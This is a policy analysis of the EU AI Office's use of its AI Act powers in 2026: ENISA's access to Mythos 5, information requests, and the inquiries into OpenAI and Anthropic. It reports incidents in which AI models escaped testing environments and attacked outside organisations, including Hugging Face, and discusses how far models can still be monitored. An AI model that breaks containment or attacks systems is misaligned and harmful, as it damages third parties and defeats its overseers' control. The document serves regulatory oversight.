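| Date | Step | Kind of step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| August 2025 to August 2026 | The AI Office discussed compliance with providers | Voluntary cooperation |
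| About April to September 2026 | The EU negotiated with Anthropic, which gave the EU's cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 | Voluntary cooperation |
| 24 August 2026 | The AI Office sent its first requests, to more than 30 companies | Information request |
| September 2026 | The same agency was also testing OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra | Voluntary cooperation, as far as is known |
| October 2026 | The Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about models that had attacked outside organisations | Information request |
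| November 2026 | The Commission asked both companies for more details | Information request |

### The year before the enforcement powers

In the first year the duties applied, the AI Office relied on informal dialogues, which the European Commission says were meant to improve how providers assess and mitigate systemic risks.

Some of this cooperation was mandatory. Providers of the most advanced models already had to notify the Commission about those models, and most providers had to hand over their technical documentation if the Office asked. But the Commission could not yet fine a provider for withholding information.

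In March 2026, an official said the larger providers were hesitant to share information. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers, describes the same period as "very cooperative", but he means the Office's approach to supervision, not how much the companies disclosed.

Commission Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen told the European Parliament in June that this would change in August, when information requests "and, where necessary, access to models will become mandatory", as Agence Europe reported. The qualifier "where necessary" matters because the Commission still needs one of the two grounds in Article 92 before it can demand access.

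### Mythos and the EU's cybersecurity agency

By June, the EU was already negotiating for access to Mythos, Anthropic's line of models with unusually strong hacking abilities, which the company has released only to a limited number of approved users. The talks lasted five months, according to BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l’UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026). They ended in September, when ENISA, the EU Agency for Cybersecurity, got access.

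Anthropic had offered ENISA access by June, so about three of those months passed between the offer and ENISA getting access. The company's halt to Mythos 5 in June may explain part of the delay.

Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026) counts the three months from when Anthropic released Mythos 5 to selected partners. The talks began around April, so they must have initially concerned an earlier Mythos model. By the time ENISA could test Mythos 5, Anthropic had a version 5.1, which the agency could not access, according to Nieuws.nl's *EU-cyberwaakhond test Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI* (2026).

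On 10 September, the Commission confirmed that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5. ENISA was to test the model's cyber capabilities and defences (The News International, *EU cybersecurity agency granted access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 model for testing*, 2026). A day later, BDM reported that ENISA was also testing OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

All the evidence suggests that ENISA's access to Mythos 5 was voluntary. Anthropic offered access before the Commission had any power to compel it, and the two sides kept negotiating afterward. In December, a Commission spokesperson said that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" to OpenAI and Anthropic. The spokesperson was answering a question about the summer's incidents, but the remark suggests that neither company had received an access decision. The remark is also the best evidence that OpenAI gave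 access to GPT-6 Astra by agreement, because much less is known about the terms of that access.

The model presumably stayed on servers that Anthropic controls. Anthropic was still choosing its users one by one, so it is unlikely to have sent a copy of the weights to Athens.

ENISA's tests were not an evaluation under Article 92, which only the Commission or the independent experts it appoints can carry out. ENISA supports the Commission department that includes the AI Office, so its findings could reach the Office if the agreement with Anthropic allows this. If they showed a dangerous capability, the Commission could cite them as a reason to investigate a systemic risk. But they would not meet the condition for a compliance check, because ENISA did not gather them under Article 91.

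### How an access decision would differ

An access decision would have given the EU a stronger position in most respects:

| | ENISA's access to Mythos 5 | Access decision under Article 92 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who sets the terms | Anthropic and the EU, by agreement | The Commission |
| Timing | Five months of talks | A deadline set in the decision |
| Versions | Mythos 5, but not 5.1 as of September | Any version that the Act covers and the evaluation needs |
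| Depth | Use of the model to test its cyber capabilities | Whatever is appropriate to the evaluation, which can include weights, source code and hosting infrastructure |
| If the company refuses | More talks | A possible fine |

If Anthropic built version 5.1 from the same pre-training run as Mythos 5, the Commission would regard the two as one model. Assuming that Anthropic had supplied Mythos 5 to someone in the EU, the Commission could then demand access to 5.1 as well, whereas ENISA could only ask for it.

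The European Commission can also require adequate speed, no automatic blocks and, where necessary, no logging of its tests. ENISA had no right to these conditions, though it may have negotiated some of them.

One advantage of agreement over compulsion is that the parties can choose any purpose. According to Nieuws.nl, ENISA was testing how well Mythos 5 detects vulnerabilities. An agency might want to know this to judge the model's danger, or to find and repair flaws in European systems before criminals find them. Article 92 covers only the first purpose, so the Commission could not use an access decision to obtain a hacking model for its own defence.

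Anthropic made its offer in June, before the new powers took effect, and ENISA got access less than six weeks after they did. The prospect of a binding decision may have sped up the last stage of the talks, or the timing may be a coincidence.

### The information requests of August 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, three weeks after it gained the power to do so. Two days later, a Commission spokesman said the requests had gone to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). Virkkunen later confirmed to Reuters that Chinese companies were among them (Dunya News, 2026, *EU tech chief Virkkunen says AI rules can tackle rogue systems*). The Commission has not named the recipients.

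The Commission sent one set of requests on safety and security and another on transparency and copyright. Accounts of the two sets differ. Reuters reports that the safety questions went to more than 30 companies and that the copyright questions followed. Nemko Digital, which sells AI compliance services, gives that figure for the copyright requests. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that Virkkunen confirmed both sets in the same week of August.

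Mätzler's account probably explains the discrepancy. He writes that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their duties under Article 55. If so, more than 30 companies received a request, and a smaller group also had to answer the safety questions. That would also fit Virkkunen's statement to the scientific panel on 9 October that the first requests went to providers of the most advanced models around the world.

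In a speech in Dublin on 14 October, Virkkunen listed the subjects as "security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used". On security, she had told the panel, the questions included whether models run in environments that they cannot break out of, according to Constantin. Nemko Digital adds some detail:

- *Theft.* The Commission wants evidence of the measures that stop people, or other AI systems, from stealing a model.
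- *Outside evaluators.* It asks what access companies give them and what the companies do about their safety recommendations.
- *Use after release.* It asks how companies monitor what people do with their models.

The question about outside evaluators is the most relevant to Article 92. The Commission has less reason to repeat an evaluation if the company gave a qualified laboratory enough time with the least restricted version of its model, then acted on the results. Favourable results prove little if the laboratory had only two days with an ordinary customer account. The answers should help the AI Office decide which models its small staff would learn most from testing.

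Documents can answer some of these questions better than others. A provider's detailed description of its defences against theft may still omit a forgotten account through which an intruder could copy the weights. Similarly, a provider may report that its monitoring blocked 10,000 harmful requests last month, but the Commission cannot judge the monitoring from that number without knowing how many requests got through. Evaluators with access could send a few hundred harmful requests of their own and count how many the provider catches.

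Access to a model would usually help less with copyright, because Article 53 requires a copyright policy and a public summary of the training content, both of which are documents. Evaluators could check whether a model reproduces long passages from a book, which would suggest that the book was in the training data, but a model can also be trained on a book without being able to reproduce it.

By sending these requests, the Commission took the step legally required before a compliance check, and did so for many companies at once. A company that answers vaguely about its outside evaluators brings an access decision on that subject closer. But the Commission cannot use a poor answer about copyright to justify testing the company's cybersecurity.

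Virkkunen was assessing responses by 9 October, so at least some companies had answered within about six and a half weeks. According to the Reuters report, the requests could lead to fines of up to 7 percent of turnover. But that is the Act's limit for prohibited AI practices, and the limit for model providers is 3 percent.

### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

The October requests were much more specific than the August ones because they followed two incidents. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had escaped a testing environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic said a Claude model had reached the internet during tests and attacked three outside organisations.

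According to Euronews, both companies had voluntarily given the AI Office documents about what happened, but the Office judged the documents insufficient before it sent its requests. This is the staged approach the Commission had promised. In any case, the Commission must make a formal request before it can evaluate a model on the compliance ground.

OpenAI had notified the EU of the Hugging Face hack under the AI Act, according to a Euractiv report from the summer. The notification slightly weakens the argument that the Act's research exemption puts the incident outside the Commission's authority, but does not refute it, because a careful company may notify a regulator without accepting that it had to.

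Virkkunen's Dublin speech is better evidence of her general position than of the inquiries. She said the Commission would "take all necessary steps" to make companies follow the rules, but she named no company, and the subjects she listed match those of the August requests. Some reports still treat the speech as an announcement of the inquiries. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), for example, says that she disclosed them there.

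On 9 October, five days before the speech, the scientific panel held a special meeting with Virkkunen. The Commission lists its subjects as incidents in which developers lost control of models, how far people can still monitor what models do, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build more capable ones. The panel then contributed questions to the requests for OpenAI and Anthropic.

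According to the European Commission, the companies had to report every instance in which a model breached containment, say whether the EU was affected, and explain what they had since changed in their risk assessment and their safety and security practices. The known incidents were public because the companies had disclosed them. By asking for every instance, the Commission was also asking whether there were others.

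In November, the news outlet Rapporteur reported that the Commission had asked both companies for additional information. According to Uuk's summary of the report, the questions were largely the same as the panel's, but the Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor. It is unclear whether this was a second formal request to each company or a supplement to the October one.

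The question about monitoring is the most likely of these to need an evaluation. Evaluators can test a current model to measure whether people can still detect misconduct by reading its written reasoning, and the company might not know the answer. How often models escaped and whom they harmed are past events that a new test can't reveal, so the Commission would need the companies' records to establish them.

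The October requests, the Commission's first known follow-up, reportedly went only to OpenAI and Anthropic, which have both signed the Code of Practice. Borak also mentions a hacking incident involving a model from Meta, which refused to sign. The Commission has warned that non-signatories may receive more requests, but the seriousness of an incident, or how much a company had disclosed about it, seems to have mattered more than whether the company had signed.

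Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against both companies and could open them that month or in January, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. Bloomberg cited people familiar with the matter. The spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies.

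Opening proceedings would not give the Commission access to any model, and it would rule out interim measures from then on.

Bloomberg's sources also suggested that the Commission might deal with the research exemption by treating the incidents as failures of risk assessment during internal research. This approach could support a fine, because both companies' duties for their released models extend to risks from development. But it would not by itself give the Commission access to the models that escaped.

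OpenAI could also argue that the Commission cannot fine it for conduct before 2 August. Its breach became public in July, when its duties already applied but the Commission could not yet impose fines. The Commission would have a stronger case if it could show that the same weakness in risk assessment continued after 2 August. An evaluation would avoid this problem because it tests a model as it is now.

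### No public access decision

No access decision under Article 92 was public by 6 December 2026. The Commission's account of the scientific panel's work in late November does not mention a qualified alert.

The spokesperson's statement makes it fairly safe to conclude that the Commission made no access decision for OpenAI or Anthropic. The evidence is weaker for the other companies, because the Commission does not have to publish these decisions and a provider might prefer not to disclose one. The Commission did not name the recipients of its August requests.

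The Commission must consult the AI Board before every evaluation, so the Board's meetings may also indicate whether one is planned. The Board met on 18 November. Uuk's summary of the meeting mentions a review of technological developments, AI literacy, market surveillance and new rules of procedure, but no planned evaluation. Representatives of 27 member states would probably struggle to keep such a plan secret for long. However, a published summary can leave out confidential business, and the Commission could consult the Board in writing before its next meeting, expected in early March.

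The panel could in theory have issued an alert that was not published. If it had done so in October, the AI Office could have responded within two weeks by sending information requests, which is roughly what it did. But the Commission describes the panel's contribution as questions, and a panel that can put its questions to the companies through the Office has less need to gather 31 votes for an alert. So the lack of an alert does not mean that the panel's members think the models are safe.

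The lack of an access decision also does not mean that the Commission is satisfied with the companies' answers. It had held the power for only four months and spent much of that time collecting the information it would need for a compliance check. The lack of a decision is weak evidence about the research exemption as well. The Commission may doubt its power over unreleased models, but it would probably have started with letters anyway.

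If the replies prove inadequate and the Commission still has not tested a model by the summer of 2027, the more likely explanation would then be a shortage of staff or political will.

### Proposals for the next step

The Commission plans to proceed in stages. It said before August that the informal dialogues would continue and "if anything, intensify". On 16 September, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen added another voluntary track, in which the EU would convene AI companies to discuss how public authorities can help them pace the development of the most advanced models (Stanciuc, 2026, *Ursula Von der Leyen backs AI slowdown in State of the Union*).

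Proceeding in stages protects companies from needless intrusion and gives the Commission a better record to defend in court, but it is slow. Nearly five months after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, the Commission was still reading replies. The same companies may also soon be discussing the pace of development with one part of the Commission while another considers fining them, which could make them more guarded with both.

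Three AI policy organisations, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, wrote the November open letter to EU leaders that criticised the reliance on providers' own declarations. They wrote it with two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell. The group wants the Commission to follow its information requests with every power it has, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market, and the EU to support an international Technology Stability Board for AI, which Canada has proposed.

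The letter says that AI systems attacked European IT systems in the recent incidents. In November, the Commission was still asking the companies whether the incidents had affected the EU, so the signatories either had information that the Commission lacked or were too confident. Their argument for evaluations does not depend on that claim, since a model that breaks into an American company's network could break into a European one.

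The argument for removing models from the market is weaker at this stage because the Commission has only the companies' own accounts to justify such a severe measure. An evaluation could provide the missing evidence or show that the companies have fixed the problem.

Virkkunen rejects the objection from some technology companies that the EU's rules are already outdated. She told Reuters that the Act covers the whole lifecycle of a model and that legislators had anticipated new developments by requiring risk assessments, outside experts and continued monitoring. She is right that the duties are broad enough to apply to new kinds of risk. But her statement about the lifecycle is the Commission's reading of the Act, and it omits the exemption for research before release, which is the basis of lawyers' main objection to the current inquiries.

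Hungary's proposal to place EU safety teams inside AI companies, reported in Martino Lena's critique of the Code, would address that gap more directly. The summer's incidents happened during tests, and a resident team could have asked beforehand what would happen if the model escaped. US bank supervisors have long kept examiners at the largest banks for similar reasons.

Article 92 does not provide for such teams, because it allows access only for an evaluation with a stated purpose. Permanent teams would need the company's agreement or a change in the law. They would also take people from the AI Office's small safety team. Officials who spend years alongside a company's engineers may also come to see its risks as the engineers do.

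A compulsory version would also need some cooperation from the US government, because most of the companies concerned are American and EU officials cannot exercise public powers in California without US consent. According to Uuk, the Financial Times reported in November that Brussels had so far failed to persuade President Trump to support a global agreement on AI. The EU was trying again after the Democrats won both chambers of Congress, and von der Leyen said working with Congress would take time.

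That disagreement concerns an international pact, and the Commission does not need US approval to send an access decision to a company that sells its model in the EU. Virkkunen is still pursuing the subject through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations, arguing that incidents like the Hugging Face hack often cross borders and are likely to happen again.
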